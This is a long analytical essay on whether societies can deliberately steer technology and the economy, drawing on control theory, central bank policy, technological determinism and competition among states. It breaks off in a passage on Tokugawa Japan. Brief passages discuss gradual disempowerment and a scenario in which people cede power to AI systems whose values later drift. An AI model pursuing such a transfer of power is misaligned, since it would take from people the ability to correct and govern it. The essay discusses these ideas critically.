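# Can Humanity Steer Technological and Economic Progress?

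## What steering a civilization would require

People make every decision that shapes the world's technology and economy, including what to invent, what to buy, whom to hire and what to forbid. No one coordinates these decisions, and their combined result over decades often looks like something nobody chose. Whether people could choose it is an old question in the history of technology, economics and political theory, and the rapid development of artificial intelligence (AI) has made it more urgent.

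Edward Lee's *Are We Losing Control?* (2021) gives a small example of how everyone involved can act on purpose and still produce a result that hardly anyone wanted. Legislators passed privacy laws to protect people's data, but most people got pop-ups that make them choose between accepting terms they cannot understand and leaving the website.

The *techno-economic system* consists of the world's firms, states, markets, laboratories and machines, and the interactions among them. *Steering* means deliberately changing this system's long-run course in a direction chosen beforehand. A society that drifts into prosperity has therefore not steered there, even if historians later find a purpose in what happened. A *lever* is a means by which an identifiable actor can change a large part of the system with limited effort. *Collective agency* is the ability of many people to form a shared aim, act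 on it together and correct course.

Lee, an engineer, doubts that the idea of steering makes sense for the whole species. Lee finds it absurd to think of 7.8 billion people collectively controlling anything, and it is unclear which smaller group "we" could mean instead. Lee also objects to the comparison with driving a car, because roads stay put while each new development in technology changes the terrain ahead.

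### What any control needs

Engineers, managers and soldiers each define control differently. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. This definition is broad enough to apply to a person, a company or a species. Under it, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does, and a lottery winner did not control the draw, because luck is not reliable. Likewise, a government does not steer progress by banning a technology that would have failed in the market anyway.

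Steering a civilization requires an aim, knowledge, a means of acting and the ability to sustain the effort. The people who hold the aim must be able to revise it when it proves unattainable or stops serving them. Their knowledge has to cover both the current situation and what an action will do. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, who worked in cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and organizations), expressed this requirement as a theorem in 1970, which states that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system.

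The instrument has to move the system far enough. Ashby gave this an exact form in 1956, in the law of requisite variety, where "variety" means the number of distinct possibilities. Suppose that twelve different disturbances can strike a system, that its regulator has four possible responses, and that under any one response different disturbances lead to different outcomes. The regulator then cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below twelve divided by four, which is three. Holding the system to a single outcome would take twelve responses. In general:

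variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances ÷ variety of responses

Chin and colleagues illustrate the law with a thermostat. A heater too weak for a blizzard will fail no matter how good its thermometer is, and a powerful heater will fail if its thermostat reads the temperature only once a year.

Staying power means being able to keep using the instrument against resistance. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do, so a strong heater that its owner never runs at full power counts as a weak one for the purposes of control. Likewise, a tax is a weak lever if no government could survive imposing it. Large systems also work through people who have goals of their own, as a delivery company works through its drivers. The company uses pay, rules and bonuses to align the drivers' goals with its own, at least where the two overlap, and it loses control when they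 diverge.

### A lever at work: the central bank

Monetary policy is one of the clearest cases of deliberate economic control. In the United Kingdom, the government sets a target of 2% inflation over the medium term, and the Bank of England, the central bank, pursues it. According to the Bank's public guide *Monetary policy*, a nine-person committee votes eight times a year on the main instrument, Bank Rate, which is the interest the Bank pays on money that commercial banks and similar firms leave with it overnight. When the committee raises Bank Rate, commercial banks charge more for loans and pay more on savings. Households and firms then borrow and spend less, it becomes harder for companies to raise prices and for workers to win higher pay, and inflation falls. The full effect takes around 18 to 24 months, so the committee has to act on a forecast.

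Events in 2026 strained every part of this arrangement. In February the Bank of England expected inflation to fall to 2.0% by the third quarter, but conflict in the Middle East then drove up oil and gas prices. In the Bank's *Monetary Policy Report* for April 2026, the committee acknowledged that monetary policy "cannot influence energy prices", and the Bank published three scenarios instead of one central forecast. All three assumed the same path for interest rates, yet projected inflation in the second quarter of 2027 was 2.9%, 3.2% or 5.6%, depending on how expensive energy became, how long it stayed expensive, and how households, wages and other prices responded.

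By September inflation stood at 3.5%. According to the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* for November, the committee voted 8–1 that month to raise Bank Rate from 3.75% to 4%, and the one dissenter wanted a larger rise. The Business Times noted in *Bank of England raises rates for first time since 2023* (2026) that the decision would increase borrowing costs for businesses and many homeowners while the prime minister was trying to ease the cost of living. Ministers set the inflation target but have no vote on the rate, and this separation gives the committee much of its power to persist with such decisions.

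Even so, the Bank expects inflation to peak at 4.9% in the second quarter of 2027 and to return to 2% only in 2029, according to finanzen.at's *Im Rahmen der Erwartungen* (2026). A rate rise in November 2026 takes full effect between May and November 2028, roughly a year or more after that peak. The committee is trying to keep high energy prices from feeding into wages and all other prices, not to prevent the peak. Raising rates more sharply would weaken the economy.

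So monetary policy gives real but narrow control. US law requires the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, to promote stable prices and maximum employment. The Federal Reserve's *Statement on Longer Run Goals* (2026) sets a numerical goal for inflation, 2%, because monetary policy is the main influence on inflation over the long run. It sets no numerical goal for employment, because maximum employment depends largely on other things and nobody can measure it directly. Chin and colleagues make the general point that an actor can control one goal but not another, even when one is a step towards the other.

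Neither central bank chooses which technologies firms build with borrowed money, or who loses work to them. Monetary policy also has advantages that few efforts to steer technology have: a monthly price index, a numerical target, and a single body with the legal authority to act, which can reverse its decision at its next meeting.

### Five things people call steering

Arguments about steering technology often go wrong because the two sides mean different things by it. Steering can mean stopping a technology, delaying it, changing its direction, changing the order in which technologies arrive, or deciding who benefits. Stopping and delaying are both forms of *restraint*, which means not developing or not deploying a technology that someone had a strong reason to pursue, though with delay the restraint is temporary. *Differential technology development* means changing the order for safety,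 by speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones so that the protective ones arrive first.

| Meaning | Who has to act | What success would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Everyone able to build or use the technology, indefinitely | It stays unbuilt or unused while someone still has strong reason to want it |
| Delaying | The leading developers, for as long as the delay lasts | It arrives later than it otherwise would have |
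| Changing direction | Sometimes a single large funder, buyer or regulator | A different design or use wins |
| Changing the order | Whoever can hurry one technology or hold back another | The protective technology is ready first |
| Deciding who benefits | A body able to tax, regulate or own | Gains and losses fall on different people |

These tasks differ in how many people must cooperate and for how long, so evidence that a society can do one is not evidence that it can do another. If a dozen countries halted work on a technique for ten years and then resumed, that would be good evidence that states can delay a technology and some evidence that they cannot stop one. If a subsidy made a clean engine cheaper than a dirty one, the government would have changed the direction of invention without asking any firm to give up a profit, so the change would not be evidence of whether firms would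 have given one up.

The same caution applies to failures. A history of broken bans is weak evidence against redirection, because one defector can break a ban but does not make the clean engine expensive again. A state may also share the gains from automation fairly without having influenced what engineers automated.

### A species with nobody in charge

Chin and colleagues argue that humanity differs from a company or a state in kind as well as in size, because it has no seat of authority, no explicit objectives and no designed control loop. A control loop is a repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening. A central bank has a committee and a mandate, and the Bank of England's committee goes through this cycle eight times a year. Humanity's goals emerge instead from culture, markets and the competition of ideas among billions of people. Chin and colleagues define control at this scale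 as humanity's collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future. They expect that if people lose control, it will mostly be through many local and often sensible acts of delegation, a process that other researchers call gradual disempowerment.

They leave open the possibility of control at this scale. Their example of a loop that worked is the protection of the ozone layer. Scientists detected that chlorofluorocarbons, a family of industrial chemicals, were thinning the layer, governments agreed to ban them, and the layer has gradually begun to recover. They also cite the United Nations' development goals and the Kyoto Protocol as signs that some means of setting common goals exists, although setting a goal is only half of their definition. They would reply to Lee's worry about billions of people that a shepherd can move a flock without directing each sheep, but the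 comparison is limited because humanity has no equivalent of the shepherd.

Their account is too generous in letting an observer infer a group's goals from its behaviour. For example, it holds that mathematicians collectively pursue mathematical truth, though nobody ever gave the field that goal. By this standard, humanity would almost always seem to achieve its goals, because whatever it ends up doing becomes evidence of what it wanted. Steering requires an aim that people stated before the result came in. The ozone agreements meet this requirement, but much of what people call progress would not.

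Lee argues that humans are not losing control of technology because they never had it. But Lee also thinks that people can nudge technology along, and remarks that gentle nudging can redirect even a supertanker. If nudges reliably move technology in a direction that someone chose, then someone is steering it. The dispute is therefore about how reliable the nudges are.

### Rowing and steering

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, also pictures the world as a ship. *Rowing* means helping it reach its current destination faster by advancing science, technology and growth. *Steering* means anticipating where it could end up and heading somewhere better. He distinguishes both from holding the ship in place, seeking fairer relations among the people on board, and mutinying against whoever runs it. His sense of "steering" is therefore narrower than the everyday one,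 because it excludes deciding who benefits.

Governments have sped up invention by paying for research and schooling, but this is rowing, and it does not show that they can steer. Karnofsky finds the record of attempts to steer unimpressive. He names historical communism, with its long-term utopian vision, as an embarrassing case. He also reports that people have searched for examples of someone foreseeing a particular development more than 10 to 20 years away and intervening successfully, and have not found much. Rowing, by contrast, seems to have made most lives better over the last two hundred years, for reasons he says he does not understand.

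He still favours steering, mainly because he thinks climate change and advanced AI are easier to foresee than the great changes of the past were. Even if he is right about what we can foresee, someone would still need a tool strong enough to change the outcome and the power to keep using it.

### Five positions

Technological determinists hold that technology develops by its own logic, shapes society, or both, which leaves people to adapt to a course they did not set. Others think people could choose differently, but that military and economic competition punishes the societies that do. Defenders of ordinary institutions reply that laws, markets, taxes and public research already steer technology, though piecemeal and imperfectly. Theorists of gradual disempowerment believe that institutions have served people largely because they depended on people's work and cooperation, and that AI may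 end that dependence. A last group thinks humanity has not yet built the capacity to steer. They use the term "Choice Transition" for a possible shift after which deliberate choice, rather than blind forces, would decide what shapes the future.

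## The view that technology follows its own course

Technological determinism covers two separate claims. One is that the technology people use determines how they work, whom they obey and even what they want. The other is that inventions arrive in an order nobody chose. Writers often present evidence for one claim as though it supported both.

In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) asked separately whether technologies must arrive in a certain order and whether they determine the kind of society that uses them. He considered Karl Marx's claim that the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill society with the industrial capitalist. Heilbroner thought the steam-mill did have to come after the hand-mill, but he was less sure that it had to bring capitalists. Steam-powered machinery needed workers to come to the factory and keep its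 hours, and managers to coordinate them. Yet the Soviet Union used much the same machinery without capitalists, so Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had written "industrial manager".

### Systems that run their human parts

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul gave the claim about society its best-known form in *The Technological Society*, published in English in 1964. His subject is *technique*, which he defines as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field of activity (quoted in P2P Foundation's *Technological Society*). The term covers far more than machines, and includes a hospital's admission procedure and a party's way of winning votes. Once someone has found the most efficient method, everyone who wants the result has a reason to adopt it, and a decision about how to live becomes a calculation about means. *Confronting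 the Technological Society* (Matlack, 2014) explains that, in Ellul's view, the technical complex now develops on its own and suppresses the conditions under which people might find a way out.

Walter Ong, a Jesuit priest and professor of English who responded to Ellul at a conference, agreed with much of this but complained that Ellul "makes technology a Frankenstein's monster". Methods do nothing until people use them, so anyone who thinks methods have power over people has to explain why people keep using them.

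In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) offers an explanation of how technology could follow its own course. Technologies depend on other technologies. A car is useless without roads, fuel and traffic control, so a society that wants cars must also supply what Winner, as quoted by The Society Pages, calls "the entire set of means to the means". People then adjust their goals to fit the means they have, which Winner calls "reverse adaptation", according to Mars Hill Audio. For example, a general need to get around becomes a need for cars and airlines.

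Winner's most detailed example comes from Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolt Sámi, a reindeer-herding people in Finland. In the 1960s a schoolteacher brought a snowmobile to the region for fishing trips, and herders soon found that they could use snowmobiles to do the yearly roundup in a single operation. They stopped herding through the winter, and the once tame reindeer went wild, so that only organized groups of snowmobiles could bring them in. The herds shrank, possibly because stampedes harmed pregnant females. Many families could not afford snowmobiles, sold their animals and left herding. A highly egalitarian society very quickly became unequal, and those who did well acquired new needs, such as telephones and washing machines.

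The Skolts chose the snowmobile for a sensible reason, but nobody chose the changes that followed. Winner, drawing on Marx, calls this adaptation rather than choice. He thinks most people deal with technology this way, because each generation inherits machines it never chose. He suggests "technological drift" may be a better label than determinism, since many innovations, each introduced for narrow reasons, interact in ways no one anticipates. Democratic politics copes badly with drift because people organize to defend an interest only when they know it is in danger. By then the change has often taken hold, so they can only ask for compensation.

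Winner thinks some such effects were foreseeable. Cities could have anticipated rising noise and limited it before it endangered health. He thinks they failed to because Western societies count on technology to do more than anyone planned, and accept the bad surprises for the sake of the good ones. His position is weaker than determinism, because people can break a habit of not looking ahead, though it may be hard.

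### The technosphere

Peter Haff, a physicist and emeritus professor of geology and engineering, thinks the obstacle lies in the structure of the system. He uses the term *technosphere* for the network of the world's people and their artefacts, including states, banks, farms and armies, considered as a physical system like the atmosphere. It largely overlaps with the techno-economic system. *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene* (Haff, 2014) summarizes its behaviour in six rules.

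| Rule | What Haff claims | An everyday illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccessibility | Large components cannot directly influence the behaviour of their human parts | A national economy affects a worker through an employer |
| Impotence | Most people cannot significantly influence large technological systems | One commuter who stops driving does not change the oil industry |
| Control | A person cannot control a technological system that has more behaviours than the person has | No engineer can respond to everything that happens on the internet |
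| Reciprocity | A person can interact directly only with systems of the person's own size | A customer deals with a clerk, not with the banking system |
| Performance | Most people must do at least some work that keeps the technosphere going | People run its power stations, write its software and buy its products |
| Provision | The technosphere must give most people an environment in which they can survive and function | Food and medicine reach most of the people who do that work |

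The rule of control draws on Ashby's law of requisite variety, according to which a regulator with too few responses cannot hold a system to a single outcome. Haff (2023) notes in *Technosphere* that the technosphere grew piecemeal, without a design, and has worked on a global scale for years although nobody understands its underlying dynamics. He infers that it has more modes of behaviour than anyone trying to control it knows of or could regulate, and is therefore largely beyond human control.

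Haff expects the technosphere to resist changes that would make it work less well, and he thinks people cannot leave it, though he does not claim that they have no influence. In a passage quoted in *Hierarchical Transitions + the Rules of the Technosphere*, he estimates that about 999 of every 1,000 people owe their existence to technological systems, because the population before such systems was perhaps 10 million. He also thinks the technosphere has a purpose, which is to survive, but no consciousness. The rule of provision follows from this purpose, since the system must keep people functioning if it depends on what they do. By the same reasoning, it would not have to provide for people whose work it no longer needed.

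The weak step in this argument is from variety to control. How much variety a regulator needs depends on what it regulates. A thermostat can hold a room's temperature steady without matching the motion of every molecule, and a central bank can influence inflation without knowing what each firm will do next. According to *The Value of being Unmanageable Variety and Creativity in CyberSpace* (2024), the possible combinations of elements for just five building materials exceed what anyone could compute, yet builders choose materials every day. Haff has a good argument that nobody can control everything the technosphere does, but people may still be able to change one important feature of it.

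Haff's own advice assumes that someone can steer technology, in the sense of changing its direction. He thinks human well-being requires ever more energy, and that the side effects of using it will eventually come too fast for people to adjust. For the short run, he suggests a compromise in which people support the growth in energy use but more of the energy goes into fields such as medicine or removing carbon from the air.

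In *The technosphere in Earth system analysis*, Donges, Lucht and colleagues (2017) argue that Haff leaves out the level at which people exert influence. Haff compares a single person with a planetary system, but governments, international institutions and social movements stand between the two. Individuals can influence these bodies, which can govern or transform large technologies, a capacity Donges and colleagues call *macro-agency*. It arises from the actions of individuals and has no independent will, and earlier decisions constrain it more than they constrain a person. Haff's rule of reciprocity seems to allow for macro-agency, because a state is roughly the same size as a power grid.

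They also point out that people, unlike the atmosphere, reflect on their situation and change what they do as a result. They give the ban on chlorofluorocarbons and Germany's exit from nuclear power as examples of societies opting out of large technologies. These cases count against the idea that technology is completely autonomous, but in both, people had other ways to get most of what the technology gave them.

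They also object, less convincingly, that if Haff were right, efforts to reach global goals for sustainable development would be futile. Haff replies that a detached view of physical limits shows which goals are achievable, and he is right that an unwelcome conclusion can still be true. Donges and colleagues also report a finding that favours him. World3, the computer model behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*, simulates population, capital, agriculture, resources and pollution, and contains no planner pursuing a goal. Its projections have nevertheless closely matched the world's use of energy and materials since the early 1970s. This suggests that four decades of policy did little to move these totals away from the model's projections, although the totals are too coarse to show a change such as the ban on chlorofluorocarbons.

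### The tech tree

Inventions depend on earlier inventions. Nobody could build a telescope before someone could grind lenses, or light a city with electricity before someone could generate it. This order of dependence is called the *tech tree*.

Heilbroner expected technology to develop in a rough sequence because it depends on knowledge and industrial skill. People cannot build what nobody yet understands, and they may lack the skill to build what they do understand. Hero of Alexandria described a steam engine in antiquity, but it was a toy. A useful engine needed large, reasonably accurate iron cylinders, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton still had trouble fitting the piston to the cylinder in the eighteenth century. The engine also needed many other industries that could adapt their products to it, which took a large stock of capital. Heilbroner called his evidence suggestive and claimed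 only that the idea deserved further study.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of the automation start-up Mechanize, go much further in *The future of AI is already written*. They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anyone chooses now. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, which barriers can delay but cannot stop from reaching the valley floor.

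Barnett and colleagues begin with inventions that several people made at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the method still used to produce the world's aluminium, dissolving aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for almost identical telephones. Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly ran his first jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle in Britain ran his in April. Barnett and colleagues infer that invention follows quickly once its prerequisites exist. They estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

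Barnett and colleagues also cite similarities between societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been apart for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated farming, cities on rectangular grids, currency, tax officials, hereditary nobles and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues compare this to the eyes of vertebrates and octopuses, which evolved separately into much the same design. They conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

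They next consider technologies that societies have restricted. They argue that a society can easily give up a technology when a substitute works about as well for about the same price, which is how they explain the retreat from nuclear power. They see the real test as a technology that nothing can replace, such as nuclear weapons. They also cite past attempts at restriction that failed. Catholic monarchies censored the printing press but could not stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, but the effort failed within five years. They accept that human cloning looks like a counterexample, but think it shows little because cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage.

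Finally, they apply this to AI. A person with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, whereas a factory can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. They think a machine could in principle do any task, so in almost every job they expect systems that replace workers to outcompete tools that assist them. On this view, the only choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about.

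### The forecast and the recommendation

Barnett and colleagues also think full automation will be good, and they want to speed it up. They expect material abundance, cures that greatly extend billions of lives, and perhaps an end to chronic pain. The tech tree doesn't support this part of their case, because an invention can be both unavoidable and harmful.

*Water Above the Ocean*, an essay by a self-described technodeterminist, points out that the forecast's proponents argue for it at length but offer only a paragraph and a half of possibilities for the good outcome. The essay agrees that the way a society produces things largely shapes how it treats its members, but draws the opposite conclusion. If governments stop depending on their citizens' work, the citizens have less reason to expect good treatment.

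In 2023, Barnett himself described a way automation could go wrong, in which people would retire and cede power to AI systems whose values later drifted. He called this outcome very bad, but has since said that he chose his words poorly. He objects mainly to AI systems taking power by force, and thinks a voluntary handover through law and trade would probably be good or at least neutral. His approval therefore depends on a moral view about who should hold power, as well as on a forecast.

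The online movement effective accelerationism also treats the joint advance of technology and markets as practically unstoppable and wants to speed it up. The philosopher Nick Land, an earlier accelerationist, wrote that "Earth is captured by a technocapital singularity". His accelerationism is openly anti-humanist, so an accelerationist may welcome a future that isn't good for people.

Barnett and colleagues want to hasten automation because they think a difference of years matters, and they accept that restrictions can delay a technology. If so, people have some control over when a technology arrives, even if its arrival is inevitable. *Water Above the Ocean* adds that how an inevitable change happens can matter too. Britain was bound to lose its empire, the essay argues, but Canada and Australia gained independence slowly and peacefully, while in India millions of people lost their homes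 and hundreds of thousands died.

### What multiple discovery shows

The sociologist Robert K. Merton studied multiple discovery, in which two or more people make the same discovery independently. Barnett and colleagues quote his conclusion that such discoveries are "in principle the dominant pattern" in science, and that discoveries made only once need a special explanation.

Chance alone can produce many multiples, as the psychologist Dean Simonton has shown with a model based on the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counting independent events. Suppose that each findable thing attracts an average of λ independent discoverers in some period. The probability that exactly *k* people find it is then:

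P(*k*) = λ^*k* × e^(−λ) ÷ *k*!

If λ is 1, the probability that nobody finds a given thing is e^(−1), or about 37%. Out of 100 findable things, people would miss about 37, find 37 once, 18 twice and 8 three or more times. Multiples would be common, with 26 in all, even though people would miss more than a third of what they could have found.

Single discoveries still outnumber multiples in this example. Multiples would be the majority of discoveries only if λ exceeded about 1.26, and even then people would miss up to 28% of findable things. But real records may undercount multiples, because a researcher who hears that a rival has succeeded often stops work.

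Inevitability depends on what happens as the search continues. If λ stays constant, the missed share shrinks each period.

| Average discoverers per period (λ) | Missed after one period | Missed after five periods |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | under 0.01% |
| 1 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 61% |

With an average of one discoverer per period, nearly every discovery is eventually made, but often late. The delay hardly matters if a period is a year, but if it is a generation, a discovery that people miss three times in a row is made in a different century. The model therefore gives determinists a good argument that discoveries will be made in the long run, but a much weaker one about when.

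It also takes λ as given, although λ depends on how many people are looking, who pays them and whether the law allows it. Bell and Gray worked in the same country, under the same patent law. If Bell had given up, Gray would still have had a telephone, but a rule that stopped both of them might have delayed it. Multiple discovery is strong evidence that no single inventor was indispensable, but it is not evidence that the institutions around all the inventors made no difference.

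Findable things also don't all attract the same interest. Suppose that half of them attract an average of two discoverers per period and the other half attract none. The overall average is still one, but people miss 57% of findable things in the first period, and the neglected half stays unfound as long as nobody looks for it. We cannot tell from a list of famous multiples how large this neglected group is, because the list contains only things that people found.

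Even a multiple discovery does not guarantee that anyone will use the result. Heilbroner gives the example of manufacturing with interchangeable parts, which began in France and then independently in England, but took root in neither country for lack of government interest or market demand. It succeeded in the United States, mainly because it had government support, labour was expensive and there were no guild traditions. Heilbroner also quotes the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan, who counted 21 basically different means of flying and 20 or 30 ways to control birth. Heilbroner takes such clusters as a sign that inventions arrive when their time has come. The clusters also suggest that a society bound to get flight or birth control may still have a choice of designs.

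### How far separate societies converged

The comparison between Aztecs and Spaniards shows similarities but omits some important differences. Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the things that distant civilizations developed independently. Mesoamerican craftsmen did put wheels on small figurines, but the Aztecs had no wheeled transport. The usual explanation is that they had no large animals to pull carts. A determinist can accept this, since societies with different resources should solve the same problem differently, but it means that the tech tree alone does not determine what a society builds.

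A list of civilizations also overstates the number of independent cases. Societies across Europe, Asia and North Africa exchanged crops, tools and ideas for thousands of years, so their similarities are partly due to copying. The zero used in Spain, for example, came from India through the Arab world. The Americas are the best independent comparison, so the absence of carts there matters more than it would in one society among dozens.

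In *No True Scotland*, Matthijs Maas (2026) argues that determinists tend to dismiss exceptions to their view too quickly. Cahokia, in North America, became a complex and powerful hierarchical society without writing. Pacific islanders navigated using charts made of sticks. A determinist may reply that these were not truly technological civilizations. Maas objects that if people define civilization by stone monuments, standing armies and writing, it is circular to conclude that all civilizations have them.

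The historical record is also skewed toward what survives. In the second century the Kushans built wooden towers in what is now Peshawar that were 400 to 700 feet high, taller than almost anything in Rome. Lightning eventually burned them down. Maas infers that historians know more about societies that built in stone, and may underestimate how many different paths people took.

The best reason to discount premodern cases is that the Industrial Revolution changed how innovation works. Heilbroner took this view in later work, which Maas quotes. He thought that under capitalism an "economic force field" guides technical change, so its path is easier to explain in the nineteenth-century United States than in ancient China or Rome. Maas replies that premodern societies were hardly static, and that historians disagree about what caused the Industrial Revolution. Which earlier inventions mattered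 depends on that cause. Few were essential if it was mainly cheap coal, but a different set mattered if it was the printing press. He therefore wants to admit premodern cases as evidence and weigh each one, while accepting that societies more recent and more like ours may teach us more.

That rule is sensible, but it does not settle the matter. Although Cahokia flourished without writing, a modern state might not flourish without computers while its rivals had them.

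### From a fixed order to a fixed future

Ilija Lichkovski argues that Barnett and colleagues overlook how much can depend on a few people at decisive moments. On 26 September 1983 Soviet warning systems reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged correctly that it was a false alarm. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Vasili Arkhipov refused to agree to the launch of a nuclear torpedo from his submarine. Either man might have started a nuclear war by deciding differently. Lichkovski thinks the effects of such moments add up, so histories diverge over time, whereas Barnett and colleagues expect them to converge.

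These examples refute the claim that the future course of civilization is already fixed, at least if a nuclear war counts as a change of course. They are weaker evidence against the claim about the order of inventions, because both men were deciding whether to use weapons that already existed. Lichkovski's example of printing is more relevant, because it shows the same invention leading to different results in different societies. Printers in China had movable type centuries before Johannes Gutenberg, but it had far larger effects in Europe, where printers needed only a small alphabet instead of thousands of characters.

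Under the test of irreplaceable technologies, if a society gives up a technology, a determinist can always say that it had a substitute or that its advantages came too slowly to matter. No case of restraint could count against the theory unless someone says beforehand which technologies are irreplaceable. The failed restrictions on printing, machinery and encryption were also imposed by only some governments, while people elsewhere were free to carry on, so their failure is little evidence about a restriction that all the main rivals accept.

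Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher who has worked on gradual disempowerment, discusses in a reply whether rivals could agree. He accepts that humanity is not very coordinated at present, but he thinks it is becoming more so, and that a civilization able to act intentionally could choose which technologies to develop. He thinks the outcome depends on a race between people who build tools for coordination and people who build technology that makes human labour worthless. Kulveit offers no measure of the trend towards coordination, so his reply shows that humanity could avoid lasting helplessness, but not that it probably will.

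Heilbroner had made a similar point in 1967. He thought determinism was a problem of a particular period, when markets and science had unleashed technical change but the means of guiding it were still rudimentary. He expected the problem to last until the public had far more control over technology.

Belief in determinism can delay that control. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who observe that although technology may not drive history, influential people's belief that it does has real consequences. For example, a founder who thinks someone else will automate the work anyway has one less reason not to automate it.

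Still, the founder may be right that someone else would do it. Barnett and colleagues say that attempts to prevent a technology fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages" to those who adopt it. These are advantages over rivals, so the strongest argument Barnett and colleagues give for inevitability is based on competition, much more than on the order in which inventions depend on one another. Allan Dafoe has analysed such competition as a process of selection among societies.

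## The view that competition removes the choice

The historian Lynn White Jr. wrote in 1962 that a new device merely opens a door and does not compel anyone to enter. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, accepts that technology only opens the door. But he told the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours in 2025 that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

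Dafoe had set out the argument ten years earlier in *On Technological Determinism* (2015), where he called it *military-economic adaptationism*. Suppose several societies learn of a new technology. Each can ignore it for as long as the others do. If one adopts it and grows richer or stronger, the rest must adopt it too or lose resources to a rival that can undersell, outspend or conquer them. Eventually nearly every surviving society uses the technology, whatever its members would have preferred. People make all the decisions in this account, so it avoids Ong's complaint that Ellul had turned technology into a monster.

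### Levels of selection

Not every choice faces this pressure. A person can build almost anything in a garage, but someone who wants a new kind of art to spread everywhere will eventually need money and the tolerance of other groups. A whole way of living needs resources to sustain itself and expand, so it has to survive economic competition, and it may eventually have to defend itself against a neighbour's attack. In his doctoral thesis, Dafoe ranked the natural environment above even military competition, because a society can defeat all its rivals and still ruin the land it lives on.

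Each level limits what can last at the levels below it, but allows variation within those limits. Dafoe uses this to explain a long quarrel among historians and sociologists. From about the 1980s, many of them turned against determinism and became *social constructivists*, who study how particular people argued over a technology and settled its design. They found competing visions and dead ends, and no sign that the bicycle or the aeroplane had to look as it does. According to Dafoe, scholars usually find choice when they study events up close and a pattern when they study centuries.

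Dafoe thinks both groups see something real. Wars are rare in any short period but common in the long run. Suppose a society has a 1% chance each year of facing a threat to its survival. A historian who studies five years of its history has about a 5% chance of seeing such a threat, while one who studies 300 years has about a 95% chance. Dafoe compares the constructivists to scientists who study waves by watching the wind and throwing stones into the water. They would be wrong to dismiss a colleague who reports that the water rises and falls with the Moon, even if nobody yet knows why.

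### Adapting before the defeat

Competition can also shape a society that nobody attacks, because its government can study another country's defeat and reorganize its own army. This is much as engineers test wings in a wind tunnel to discard bad designs without crashing a plane. Dafoe calls this kind of trial in advance *vicarious selection*, a term he borrows from a historian of aviation.

This makes the theory hard to test, as Dafoe acknowledges. If a country modernizes in peacetime, Dafoe can say its leaders foresaw a threat, and a critic can say they believed in progress or wanted prestige.

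*Technological Change and the International System* examines whether countries adopt technology faster when they have more to fear from one another, using more than 90,000 observations of how fast countries took up twenty technologies over the past two centuries. Countries adopted new technology faster when power was less concentrated in a few states, which the study treats as a more competitive world. Changes in concentration came before changes in adoption, and governments' policies to promote new technology were related to worries about rising competition. Dafoe's thesis predicts this pattern, which a general faith in progress would not obviously produce. But the finding concerns speed, and a country that adopted the telephone ten years sooner under pressure might have adopted it eventually without that pressure. The finding also implies that competitive pressure rises and falls as the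 concentration of power changes.

### Japan and the gun

Dafoe looked for a community that had chosen a path competition did not reward, and settled on Japan. In his telling, the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603, gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until Japan had lost the technology. This lasted about 200 years, until the arrival of American warships ended it.

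The first part of the story is partly wrong. Portuguese traders brought matchlock muskets to Japan in 1543, according to the traditional account, and local smiths were making copies within two years. The guns spread quickly during the civil wars that followed, as *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) describes. By the 1590s gunners made up about 30% of Japanese forces. After winning, the Tokugawa tried to confine gun-making to the town of Nagahama, where every order needed approval from the capital, Edo (now Tokyo). They did pay the gunsmiths a stipend even when they made nothing, so that the smiths would have no reason to sell guns without permission. Recorded production fell from 3,883 guns in 1653 to about 500 by the end of the century.

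But the Japanese kept their guns and their knowledge of how to make them. The belief that they gave up guns comes largely from a 1979 book by Noel Perrin, an American professor of English. Japanese historians reject it, as Enomoto (2018) explains in *Giving Up the Gun?*. A 1588 order required villagers to hand over their weapons, including firearms, but officials mainly wanted to stop them carrying swords, which were meant to distinguish the warrior class. Villagers kept guns for hunting and for protecting crops from boar and deer. In 1687, villagers in the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000 guns, while the domain's warriors had 200. In one mountain district, 955 households owned 436 guns in 1745, and the district had 586 guns by 1836. Gunsmiths also continued to supply the shogunate, according to *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, by Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism.

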